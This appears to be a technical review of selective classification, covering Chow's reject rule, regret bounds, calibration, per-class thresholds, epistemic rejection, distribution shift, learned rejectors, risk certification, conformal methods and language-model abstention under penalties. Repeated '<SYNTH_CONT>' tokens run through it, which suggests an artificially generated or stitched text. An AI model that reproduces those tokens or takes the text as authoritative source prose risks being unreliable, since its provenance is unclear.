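Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a real classifier has only an estimate learned from a limited number of labeled examples. Most systems use the estimate in place of the true probability. This "plug-in rule" answers when the estimated probability of being right, m̂(x), is greater than 1 − d and abstains otherwise. Its losses depend heavily on where the estimates are wrong, because an error changes the decision only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 1 − d.

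### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose the loss from abstaining is d = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9. If a model estimates 0.95 for an answer whose true probability of being right is 0.85, the plug-in rule answers, with an expected loss of 0.15 instead of the 0.10 from abstaining. The difference of 0.05 is the regret, the expected loss of a rule minus that of the best possible rule. It equals the distance from the true probability to the threshold, so it would be the same if the model had estimated 0.91 or 0.99. If the model estimates 0.91 when the true probability is 0.99, the regret is zero, because both are above the threshold.

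Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in their own *Classification with Reject Option*, proved this for two classes. Let P be the true probability of class 1 and P̂ the estimate, with d below 1/2. The rule then has two thresholds, d and 1 − d, and the identity can be written as

regret = mean[ |P − d| · u ] + mean[ |P − (1 − d)| · v ],

where u is 1 if P and P̂ lie on opposite sides of d, and 0 otherwise, and v is the same for 1 − d. An estimate on the wrong side of both thresholds makes the machine name the wrong class, and the regret is then the sum of both distances. If P is 0.05 and P̂ is 0.95, the machine names class 1 at an expected cost of 0.95, when class 2 would have cost 0.05. The regret of 0.90 is the sum of 0.05 and 0.85.

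The identity leads to a bound. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the estimate can be on the wrong side of a threshold only when the true probability is within ε of it, and each such mistake costs at most ε. Herbei and Wegkamp describe how crowded the thresholds are with two numbers, C and α, such that the share of cases within any distance t of either threshold is at most C · t^α. It follows that

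regret ≤ 2C · ε^(1 + α).

A larger α means fewer cases near the thresholds. When P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1, so the regret shrinks with the square of the estimation error. Suppose a model is overconfident and moves every P away from 1/2 by 0.05. At d = 0.1, it answers cases with P between 0.10 and 0.15 and between 0.85 and 0.90 when it should abstain. This raises the total cost per case from 0.09 to 0.0925. Doubling the overconfidence to 0.10 quadruples the added cost and brings the total to 0.10, the same as abstaining on every case.

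The rule also improves faster with more training data when fewer cases lie near the thresholds. In many simple statistical models, quadrupling the number of examples halves the estimation error. The bound on the regret then falls to a quarter of its previous value with α = 1, but only to half with α = 0, which places no limit on how many cases lie near the thresholds. If no case lies within 0.03 of a threshold, the regret is zero once every estimate is accurate to within 0.03.

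A designer with d = 0.1 therefore needs good estimates around 0.9 and can tolerate a model that confuses 0.5 with 0.7. If d rises to 0.4, the threshold moves to 0.6, and the same confusion can lead to wrong decisions about when to abstain. The bound also requires estimates close to the true probabilities everywhere. A neural network may be accurate on most inputs but almost certain of a wrong answer on a few, and each of those can add nearly as much loss as a full error.

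### Poor calibration and poor ordering

Estimated probabilities can lead to regret because their values are wrong or because they rank the cases in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier receives 100 images of each of four kinds, and the loss for each abstention, d, is 0.1. Abstaining on all 100 images of one kind adds 10 to the total loss.

| True chance of being right | Model's estimate | Cost of answering all 100 | Plug-in rule | Chow's rule |
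|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.99 | 3 | answer | answer |
| 92% | 0.95 | 8 | answer | answer |
| 80% | 0.92 | 20 | answer | abstain |
| 50% | 0.70 | 50 | abstain | abstain |
| Total cost | | | 41 | 31 |

This model is overconfident but ranks the four kinds correctly. The whole regret of 10 comes from the third row, where the machine answers 100 images whose true probability falls 0.10 short of the threshold. An operator with labeled images can fix this by recalibrating, so that an estimate of 0.92 becomes 0.80, or by raising the cutoff to 0.94. Either change lowers the total cost to 31.

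Suppose another model gives a score of 0.885 to both the 97% and the 80% images, and 0.71 to both the 92% and the 50% images. These scores are perfectly calibrated, since each equals the average accuracy of the images that receive it. The operator has three choices of cutoff.

| Images answered | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 400 | 40 |
| those scored 0.885 | 23 | 200 | 43 |
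| all | 81 | 0 | 81 |

The operator's best option is to abstain on everything, at a cost of 40. Recalibration can't help, because a 97% image and an 80% image have the same score, and any function of the score gives them the same value. When scores are calibrated, the plug-in rule makes the best decisions possible from the score alone. The remaining 9 units of cost are due to information that the score lacks.

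If the model had given the four kinds different scores in the wrong order, a recalibration method that can change their order could have corrected them. The common methods are designed to keep the order the same, or nearly the same.

One way to look for missing information is to require calibration within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall, which is called multicalibration. The scores in the last example fail this test, because 97% of the answers are right in one half of the images scored 0.885 and 80% in the other. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* draws on a proof that a classifier is strongly multicalibrated if and only if it can accurately predict its own loss. This explains why the additional network the researchers trained to predict a classifier's errors could reveal missing information. If such a network does no better than the classifier's own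 confidence, the ordering could still be improved, since a more capable network might do better.

### A threshold for each class

A classifier may be overconfident when it names one class and underconfident when it names another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that a single threshold is then not the best choice. Suppose d is 0.1, and that a digit reader's answers of "7" with a score of 0.93 are right 85% of the time, while its answers of "1" with a score of 0.87 are right 92% of the time. It should reject these 7s and accept these 1s. Any single cutoff low enough to accept the 1s also accepts the 7s, but a cutoff of 0.95 for "7" and 0.85 for "1" rejects the 7s and accepts the 1s. All errors cost the same here, so the thresholds differ only to correct the estimates, whereas in the heart clinic they differed because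 a miss cost more than a false alarm.

Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds makes the accepted answers at least as accurate as a single threshold does. This follows directly from the fact that the designer can set all the class thresholds to the same value. The gain depends on how much the errors in the estimated probabilities differ between classes. To find good thresholds, they start with no rejections and repeatedly make the threshold increase that raises accuracy most per additional rejection, until they reach the highest rejection rate the user will accept. This search does not always find the best set.

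Fumera and colleagues tested the method on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, England. The task was to classify each pixel as sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots, using 15 brightness values. They trained a small neural network and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which looks up the 21 most similar training pixels. Both were trained on 5,124 pixels and tested on another 5,820. With both classifiers, a separate threshold for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates of up to 20%. They plotted these gains without stating their size, and they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels that they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the accidents of a sample better than one can, so part of the gain might not appear on new pixels.

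A designer could instead recalibrate the answers for each class separately and then apply the usual threshold of 1 − d. In the digit example, a score of 0.93 would become 0.85 for a "7", and a score of 0.87 would become 0.92 for a "1". Vector scaling also corrects each class separately, by adjusting its raw score before the network converts the scores to probabilities. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against using it for abstention, citing a 2024 study in which it consistently made the ordering worse.

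### Noise and ignorance

A digit classifier's prediction may be uncertain because the print is smudged or because its training data included few examples of the typeface. More training data would help with the typeface but not with the smudge. Researchers call uncertainty from noise "aleatoric" and uncertainty from a lack of data "epistemic".

Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the posterior probabilities, so it abstains only because of noise. The plug-in rule usually relies on a single fitted model and treats that model's probabilities as exact, so it doesn't account for ignorance of the true probabilities. A Bayesian classifier averages the probabilities from all the models that could explain the training data, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. If it applies Chow's threshold to this average, it abstains when the combined uncertainty from noise and ignorance is large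 enough, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, proposed a rule that abstains only because of ignorance. It compares the classifier with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities, and abstains when the expected regret from answering exceeds the rejection cost. When all errors cost the same, the expected regret for an input x is

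mean over θ of [ max_k P(k | x, θ) ] − max_k P(k | x, D),

where D is the training data, θ is one of the models that could explain it, and P(k | x, D) is the averaged probability of class k. The left-hand term is how often the ideal classifier would be right, and the right-hand term is how often the actual classifier expects to be right.

Suppose the training data leave two models, A and B, equally plausible, and an image can only be a 1 or a 7.

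| P(7) under model A | P(7) under model B | Expected loss of the best answer | Part due to noise | Part due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's threshold applied to the averaged probabilities rejects all four images. The epistemic rule rejects only the image where the models give 0 and 1 and the one where they give 0.3 and 0.9. It answers when both models give 0.5, because even the ideal classifier could only guess. It also answers when they give 0.7 and 0.9, because both make 7 more likely than not, so learning which model is true would not change the answer.

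This is sensible if the fallback can read the typeface well but sees the same smudge, because handing over an image that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 would then incur a fee and gain nothing. But if the fallback always finds the right answer, for instance by asking the sender, noise is as good a reason as ignorance to hand over a case, so the classifier should count the whole expected loss.

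Soen gives a similar interpretation for log loss, which is higher when the classifier gave the true class a lower probability. Measuring this loss relative to that of the true probabilities amounts to assuming that every rejected case goes to an ideal model. Chow's rule then abstains when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, reaches a fixed limit. Computing this divergence requires the true probabilities, so Franc and Paplham's rule for log loss uses its average over the plausible models instead.

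Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated regression problems. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew a random cubic curve and generated training points around it, with more noise toward the right. They compared the epistemic rule with one based on total uncertainty and with a plug-in rule that used a single fitted curve. For each, they measured the area under a curve of regret against coverage. The epistemic rule had the smallest area at every training set size. With few training points, the rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty came from ignorance. With more points, noise dominated its decisions, and its results approached those of a rule that considers only noise.

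The test favored the epistemic rule because it scored the rules on regret, which that rule minimizes. A test of ordinary loss would have favored the rule based on total uncertainty. The simulation also gave the classifier the curve's cubic form and the amount of noise to expect at each point. A neural network doesn't have this information, and averaging over plausible models takes too much computation to do exactly. Franc and Paplham leave the necessary approximations to later work.

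### When deployment data differ from training data

The cases a classifier is used on may differ from those it was trained on. If only the mix of inputs changes, the true posteriors for each input stay the same, and so does the best decision. But the regret is an average over the cases in use, so it rises if more of them fall where the estimates are poor.

If the classes become more or less common, the posteriors change too. The smudged digit had a 0.75 probability of being a 7 when 1s and 7s were equally common. If only a quarter of the digits are 7s, that probability drops to 0.50. An operator who knows the new frequencies can correct the posteriors by reweighting them. Reweighting doesn't help when the relation between inputs and labels changes, as when a company moves password problems from one support queue to another. The tickets look the same as before, so only newly labeled ones can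 reveal the change.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, simulated both changes for software that classifies users' requests by intent. When requests outside the software's scope made up 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of the answers accepted by a policy set on the old data were correct, compared with the study's usual target of 90%. Reweighting with the exact new frequencies raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the software then answered only 45.5% of the traffic. With estimated frequencies, it answered more requests but made more mistakes.

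A change in the labels was harder to repair. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on new labels brought accuracy back to 91.3% but roughly halved the coverage, and at 10% the recalibrated software abstained on everything. Even after checking 2,000 cases, monitoring detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time, so an operator could act on many bad answers before noticing a problem.

Reweighting and new labels can correct a classifier's operating point, but its ranking of inputs by confidence may also fail. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 16 networks that convert satellite and aerial images into numerical features, with a small classifier trained on top of each. They added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. On clear images, abstaining on the 10% with the lowest confidence raised accuracy. This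 gain shrank to about zero as the damage grew, and for a few networks abstaining slightly lowered accuracy.

Part of the decline is arithmetic, because only 15% of the answers were right at the highest cloud level. Even a perfect ordering could have raised accuracy there by less than two percentage points when rejecting a tenth of the images. Excess AURC divided by its value for random scores is better evidence. The last column below approximates this ratio using the average accuracies.

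| Images | Mean accuracy | Excess AURC | Share of the value for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 0.038 | 26% |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 51% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 71% |

Between levels 3 and 5, the excess AURC hardly changes, but the ordering moves much closer to random.

The networks also became overconfident, and recalibrating them on clear images did not prevent this. At cloud level 3, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for networks trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Combining five small classifiers on top of the same network narrowed the gap somewhat at that level, but widened it at level 5 for at least one network. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method intended to represent ignorance, roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

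In networks trained on satellite or aerial images, the features changed relatively little when the image was damaged, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this kept the classifier's confidence from falling much. The evidence is a correlation across networks, but one network with equally stable features was the least overconfident of all. The damage was synthetic. The researchers also did not retrain the networks, so other training methods might give better results.

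Confidence may also rank answers by reliability but fail to fall when evidence is removed. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos, and its confidence changed only modestly when the researchers removed two thirds of the frames. Raising the cutoff still reduced the error rate, but an operator who kept the old cutoff would accept many answers based on much less evidence.

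*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that guaranteeing a classifier's accuracy after the data changes requires either assumptions about the change or permission to abstain. It points to PQ learning, a 2020 framework in which P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. A PQ learner must make few errors on the cases from Q that it answers, and it must abstain on few cases from P. It may abstain on any number of cases from Q, because a classifier trained only on clear images may have no basis for classifying cloudy ones. A related approach tests the new data as a whole and may reject all of it before classifying any case.

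## Learning a rejection rule and certifying its threshold

A designer who can't obtain true probabilities can still use labeled examples to learn when a classifier should abstain. The simplest method is to train an ordinary classifier and have it abstain when its top probability is below a threshold. Other methods make abstention part of the training. Either way, the designer has to set a threshold using a limited number of labeled cases, and may want a guarantee that errors on future cases will stay below some limit.

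### Four ways to learn when to abstain

| Method | What the designer supplies | What training minimizes | If the rejection cost changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the top probability | labeled examples | ordinary loss on all examples | move the threshold |
| Rejection cost in the loss | labeled examples and d | a substitute for errors plus d per abstention | retrain |
| Separate selection function | labeled examples and a target coverage | loss on the accepted examples, plus a penalty for low coverage | retrain for the new best coverage |
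| Uncertainty score for a fixed classifier | a finished classifier and more labeled examples | mistakes in predicting or ranking the classifier's losses | move the threshold |

The second method needs a substitute for the true objective, which counts 1 for each error and d for each abstention. A small adjustment to a network usually changes none of its decisions, so the true objective stays the same and gives no guide to which adjustments help. Designers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a function that changes gradually and whose minimum leads to the same decisions as minimizing the true objective would.

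Bartlett and Wegkamp proposed one for two classes in 2008. The classifier outputs a number z, which is positive for class 1, negative for class 2 and near zero for abstaining. Let u be z when class 1 is correct and −z when class 2 is. The loss is

- 0 if u is at least 1,
- 1 − u if u is between 0 and 1,
- 1 − u · (1 − d)/d if u is negative.

At d = 0.1, the loss rises nine times as steeply once the output has the wrong sign. The smudged digit has a 0.75 probability of being a 7 (class 1), so an output of +1 has an expected loss of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. An output of −1 has an expected loss of 7.5 and an output of 0 has a loss of 1, so the best output is 0 and the machine abstains. If the probability is 0.95, the expected loss of +1 is only 0.5 and the machine answers "7". Outputs of 0 and +1 have the same expected loss at a probability of 0.9, which is Chow's threshold.

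In 2016, Cortes and colleagues trained two functions together, a classifier and a "rejector" that decides whether to use the classifier's answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reports that the theory behind this approach covers only two classes and two families of surrogate loss. It also cites a 2019 study by Ni and colleagues in which an ordinary classifier with a threshold did better than this approach on problems with more than two classes.

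### Which side of the threshold

A classifier trained with Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss doesn't need to estimate the probability of a 7, and never does, because Chow's rule requires only the most probable class and whether its probability is above 1 − d. Charoenphakdee and colleagues cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited data shouldn't solve a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one. Here, the more general problem is estimating every probability.

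Cost-sensitive classifiers, which must always answer but treat some errors as worse than others, can reproduce Chow's rule. With two classes, the designer trains two of them. The first treats a wrong "7" as nine times as bad as a missed 7, so ideally it says "7" only when the probability of a 7 is above 0.9. The second uses the opposite weights, so ideally it says "7" whenever the probability is above 0.1. The machine gives their answer when they agree and abstains when they disagree, because the probability then lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

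With ten digits, the designer trains one classifier per digit to say whether the image shows that digit, with a threshold of 0.9. At most one digit can have a probability above 0.9, so ideal classifiers never make conflicting claims. If none of them claims the image, the machine abstains. In practice, one network with ten outputs can learn all ten classifiers, using the loss

d · φ(g_y) + (1 − d) · Σ φ(−g_k), summed over every class k other than y,

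where y is the correct class, g_k is the network's score for class k, and φ is an ordinary two-class surrogate loss.

The designer can choose φ from a wide range, including losses that can't yield probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found some of these useful when the training labels contained mistakes. But d sets the weights in the loss, so a post office has to retrain the network if a change in its clerks' pay changes d. With good probability estimates, it would only have to move a threshold.

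### Training a selection function

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) built SelectiveNet, a network that learns which cases to answer. They compare it to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions, each on a different topic, and studies only the five easiest topics. Likewise, a network that will abstain on the hardest 30% of images may do better if it doesn't use its capacity on them.

SelectiveNet has three outputs on top of shared layers. One predicts the class, and one gives a number g between 0 and 1 that determines whether to accept the case. Their joint loss is

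(average loss on accepted examples) + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²,

where c is the target coverage, the accepted examples are weighted by g, and λ = 32 in the experiments. If the target is 70% and the network accepts 60%, the penalty is 32 × 0.01 = 0.32. The third output also predicts the class, but it trains on every example and has no use afterward. Without it, the network would concentrate on part of the data before it had learned good features, and might settle on the wrong part.

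On the CIFAR-10 photographs, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.32% at 70% coverage, compared with 0.42% for a threshold on an ordinary network's top probability. With 10,000 test images, that is about 22 errors instead of 29 among the 7,000 accepted. At 95% coverage, the risks were 4.16% and 4.55%. SelectiveNet requires a separate network for each target coverage, so a designer who knows d but not the best coverage would have to train several and compare their total costs.

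With a target coverage of 70%, SelectiveNet answered 77% of the test images and the ordinary network answered only 60%. The ordinary network fell short because its threshold was set on the training images, on which a network tends to be more confident. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected the coverage by setting the threshold on new images. These need no labels, because coverage doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. By their formula, using 1,000 such images keeps the coverage within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence.

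### Scoring a finished classifier

A designer who can't retrain the classifier can train a second model to score its answers. Franc and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, one of which is loss regression. It trains the score f(x) to minimize its squared distance from the classifier's actual loss. The best such score is the conditional risk, which the designer can compare directly with d.

The second method, SELE (selective classifier learning), trains only the order of the scores. For two examples with losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, it minimizes the average of

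ℓ₁ · log(1 + exp(f(x₂) − f(x₁))).

When the classifier is wrong on the first example, the loss is 0.13 if that example's risk score is 2 higher than the second's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Minimizing this loss pushes errors toward the risky end of the list, and Franc and colleagues show that the SELE loss closely approximates AURC. A SELE score has no natural unit, so the designer needs labeled cases to find the cutoff that corresponds to a given d.

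Franc and colleagues proved that both methods recover the correct order of risks in the limit of unlimited data. They also reported that SELE scores consistently beat common alternatives.

### Do the special methods beat a simple threshold?

Later comparisons mostly favor the simple threshold. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) examined SelectiveNet and two methods that add an extra "abstain" output to the network, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training. All three did better when a threshold on the top class probability replaced their own selection mechanism. The paper concludes that the three methods' advantage came from training a better classifier, not from their selection mechanisms.

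Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, ran the largest independent test, of 18 methods on 44 data sets of images and tables. They scored each method by dividing its selective risk by the risk of always naming the most common class, so lower scores are better. With more than two classes and a target coverage of 70%, a threshold on one network's top probability scored 0.127, and a threshold on the average top probability of ten networks scored 0.117. SELE scored 0.217 and loss regression 0.256. With two classes, Deep Gamblers did worst, scoring 0.564 compared with 0.363 for the single-network threshold.

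The ten-network ensemble ranked first at every coverage, but each time at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. It also takes about ten times as long to train. Loss regression and SELE were at a disadvantage in this test because their classifiers learned from only half of the training data and their scores from the other half. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work with an existing classifier, which is the case they were designed for.

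Every method left some of the problems of simple thresholds unsolved. On seven data sets where one class made up at most a quarter of the cases, most methods accepted disproportionately few cases of the rarer class. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods had cut that class's share of the accepted cases to less than half of its original share. Two methods designed to rank cases of one class above cases of the other avoided this. Pugnana and colleagues also tested the methods on images made of random pixels, which a classifier should always reject, and no method rejected all of them on every data set.

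Newer work still combines selection with the top probability. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) uses the top probability to guide the training of the selection function, and reports lower risk than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on three image collections. In its experiments, Deep Gamblers did much worse with its own abstention output than with a threshold on the top probability. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Self-Adaptive Training improved the ordering slightly, but less than ensembles did. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) classifies diatoms, microscopic algae that indicate water quality, and uses a calibrated threshold on the top probability to pass doubtful specimens to a taxonomist.

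A designer can also choose between simple scores. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of one image with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and another with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger gap between its top two classes. Finding the best score can take many labels. For one network and a pool of 10,000 images, certifying the best of three scores took 3,949 labels against one alternative and 3,109 against the other, but about 6,690 against both at once.

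### No errors in 300 cases

Suppose the designer fixes a cutoff, draws 300 accepted cases at random, has people check them, and finds no errors. If the true selective risk is b, the probability of this result is (1 − b)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% at b = 0.0099, so the designer can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that whatever the true risk, the procedure gives a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time.

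If a check finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without an error. One error among 300 cases raises the bound to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%, although the observed error rate is 1%.

This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the same distribution as future cases, and that the designer chose the cutoff before seeing the results. A designer who instead raises the cutoff until no errors remain will get an error-free sample whatever the true risk.

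Trying several cutoffs is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 20 cutoffs all have a true risk of just over 1%, and the designer checks 300 new cases for each. Each cutoff has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The usual correction divides the allowed 5% by the number of cutoffs, so each one has to pass at 99.75% confidence. At that level, 300 cases without an error show only that the risk is below 2.0%. The correction also works when the cutoffs are tested on the same cases, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

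### Searching for a threshold

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this reasoning into a search for the highest coverage that meets a target risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labeled cases, a target r and an allowed chance of failure δ. It works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by confidence score.
2. Put the cutoff in the middle of the list, and count the n accepted cases and the e errors among them.
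3. Find the risk b at which e or fewer errors among n cases would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is log₂ m, rounded up.
4. If b is below r, lower the cutoff to halfway down the remaining part of the list. Otherwise raise it in the same way.
5. Repeat until there have been k trials, and return the last cutoff with its bound b.

Each trial halves the list, so 25,000 cases need only 15 trials, and the correction divides δ by 15.

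Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, counting an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's top five guesses. They reported that, with 99.9% confidence, the error rate was guaranteed to be at most 2% at almost 60% coverage. On a separate set of test images, the error rate was 1.89%.

But the published figures do not support that level of confidence. With ResNet-50, the search accepted about 14,850 images, of which about 269 were misclassified. If the true risk were 2%, an error count that low would occur about 5% of the time, far more often than the allowed 0.1%. The formula in step 3 gives a bound of about 2.3% on the true risk.

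The proof, which is only a sketch, also treats each cutoff as fixed in advance. But the search picks each cutoff after counting the errors at earlier ones, so with another sample it might have tried different cutoffs. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing the cutoff on half of the labeled cases and computing a single bound on the other half.

Pugnana and colleagues applied the search to most of the methods in their benchmark. It worked well for loose targets but often failed for strict ones. When the target was a tenth of the error rate of always predicting the most common class, the answers scored by loss regression averaged three times the allowed error rate. One possible reason is that the search returns a cutoff even when no cutoff meets the target. The bound it reports is then above the target, but an operator who looks only at the cutoff will not notice.

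### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a designer has 99 labeled images of digits and records the probability the classifier assigned to the correct digit in each. The fifth-lowest is 0.12, so for a new image the classifier lists every digit with a probability of at least 0.12. If the new image is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 images are equally likely, its correct digit has at most a 5% chance of falling below the cutoff. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate.

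The machine could answer when the list contains one digit and abstain otherwise, but the guarantee doesn't limit the selective risk of those answers. For 100 images, 80 of the lists might contain all ten digits and the other 20 only one. If five of those 20 lists have the wrong digit, 95% of all the lists contain the right digit, but the selective risk is 25%.

Conformal risk control limits an average loss instead. To keep the error rate E below a cap, the designer picks the lowest cutoff at which

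(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ cap,

where n is the number of labeled cases, including those on which the classifier abstains. With 999 cases and a cap of 2%, the sample may contain up to 19 errors. The method requires that a stricter cutoff never increase the loss on any case. This is true of E but not of selective risk, which can rise when the classifier withdraws correct answers. The guarantee also holds only on average over samples of labeled cases, so a particular cutoff may exceed the cap.

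A valid guarantee can still come with very low coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence scores for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the ARC-Challenge questions. The system answered 85% of the questions when the score was the model's own probability for its chosen option, but only 5% when the score came from a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer was right. Alves and Vermeersch had got their best results with such a classifier, so a trained score may work well in one system and fail in another.

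Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails if future cases differ from the labeled ones. A cutoff chosen using diatoms from one river has no guarantee on another river with different species. The assumption also fails when an agent's earlier actions affect which cases it sees later.

### Guarantees under continuous monitoring

An operator who expects the cases to change can keep checking new ones, but repeated checks need a correction, just as trying several cutoffs does. If the post office checks 300 accepted letters every day for a year and wants all 365 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, it can divide the 5% by 365. A day with no errors then gives a bound of 2.9% instead of 1%. An anytime-valid bound holds at every moment at once, so the operator can look after each new label and stop whenever the evidence is sufficient.

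In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use such a bound to decide when a whole system should stop answering. They have people label a random sample of recent cases, then add a margin for chance to the sample's error rate. If the result is above a limit, the system hands cases over, and may return to an earlier model or retrain. In tests on medical images, pictures in several styles and simulated data, the method had almost no violations of the limit at a moderate cost, and did better than raising alarms or retraining on a schedule.

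The guarantee holds even if new cases don't resemble old ones, as long as each loss is between 0 and 1 and the labeled cases are a uniformly random sample of the window. A post office that checked only the letters people complained about would violate the sampling condition.

The bound applies to the average error rate over the whole window, so it may hide a recent change. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 31% in the last 50 of 1,000 cases, the average rises by only 1.5 percentage points. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer cases to label, and the choice of formula matters a great deal when labels are scarce. With 100 labels, a standard margin for a single check at 95% confidence is about 12 percentage points, so even a sample without errors could not certify a 5% limit. For the same sample, the exact calculation used for the 300 cases gives an upper bound of 3%, which would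 certify it.

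## Whether language models follow the threshold rule

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". To follow Chow's rule, it must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with a threshold that depends on the penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining. Experiments published in 2026 show that language models abstain more when their confidence is lower. But their thresholds often depend little on the penalties given in the prompt, and in several experiments a simple rule applied outside the model did better than the model's own decisions.

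### Tests that state a threshold

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then never scores less than an abstention, so a model that always guesses can outscore one that admits ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine use this scoring. They proposed adding to each question an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, along with the scoring scheme Jiang analyzed (1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer).

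If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With the 3-point penalty for t = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile at anything above 67%.)

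The penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. The older o4-mini abstained on only 1%, with 24% right and 75% wrong. The scheme would give them these scores per 100 questions:

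| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older model scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero. From t = 0.5 upward, a model that abstained on every question would score higher than both. But these figures come from a test that stated no penalty, so neither model had a reason to abstain more at the higher thresholds.

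Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold so that a single model can adjust to the penalty for wrong answers and be best at every threshold. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does best under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains does best under others.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a slightly different version of the proposal in *Nature* in April 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. This scoring leads to the same threshold and is easier to explain, since a model that gets 75% credit for abstaining should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues tested it on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*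 (Moon, 2026) reports that all four abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 each scored less than it would have by always abstaining.

### More abstention, same threshold

Moon ran the same kind of test on 12 versions of four smaller open models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Given only the scoring rule, with t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

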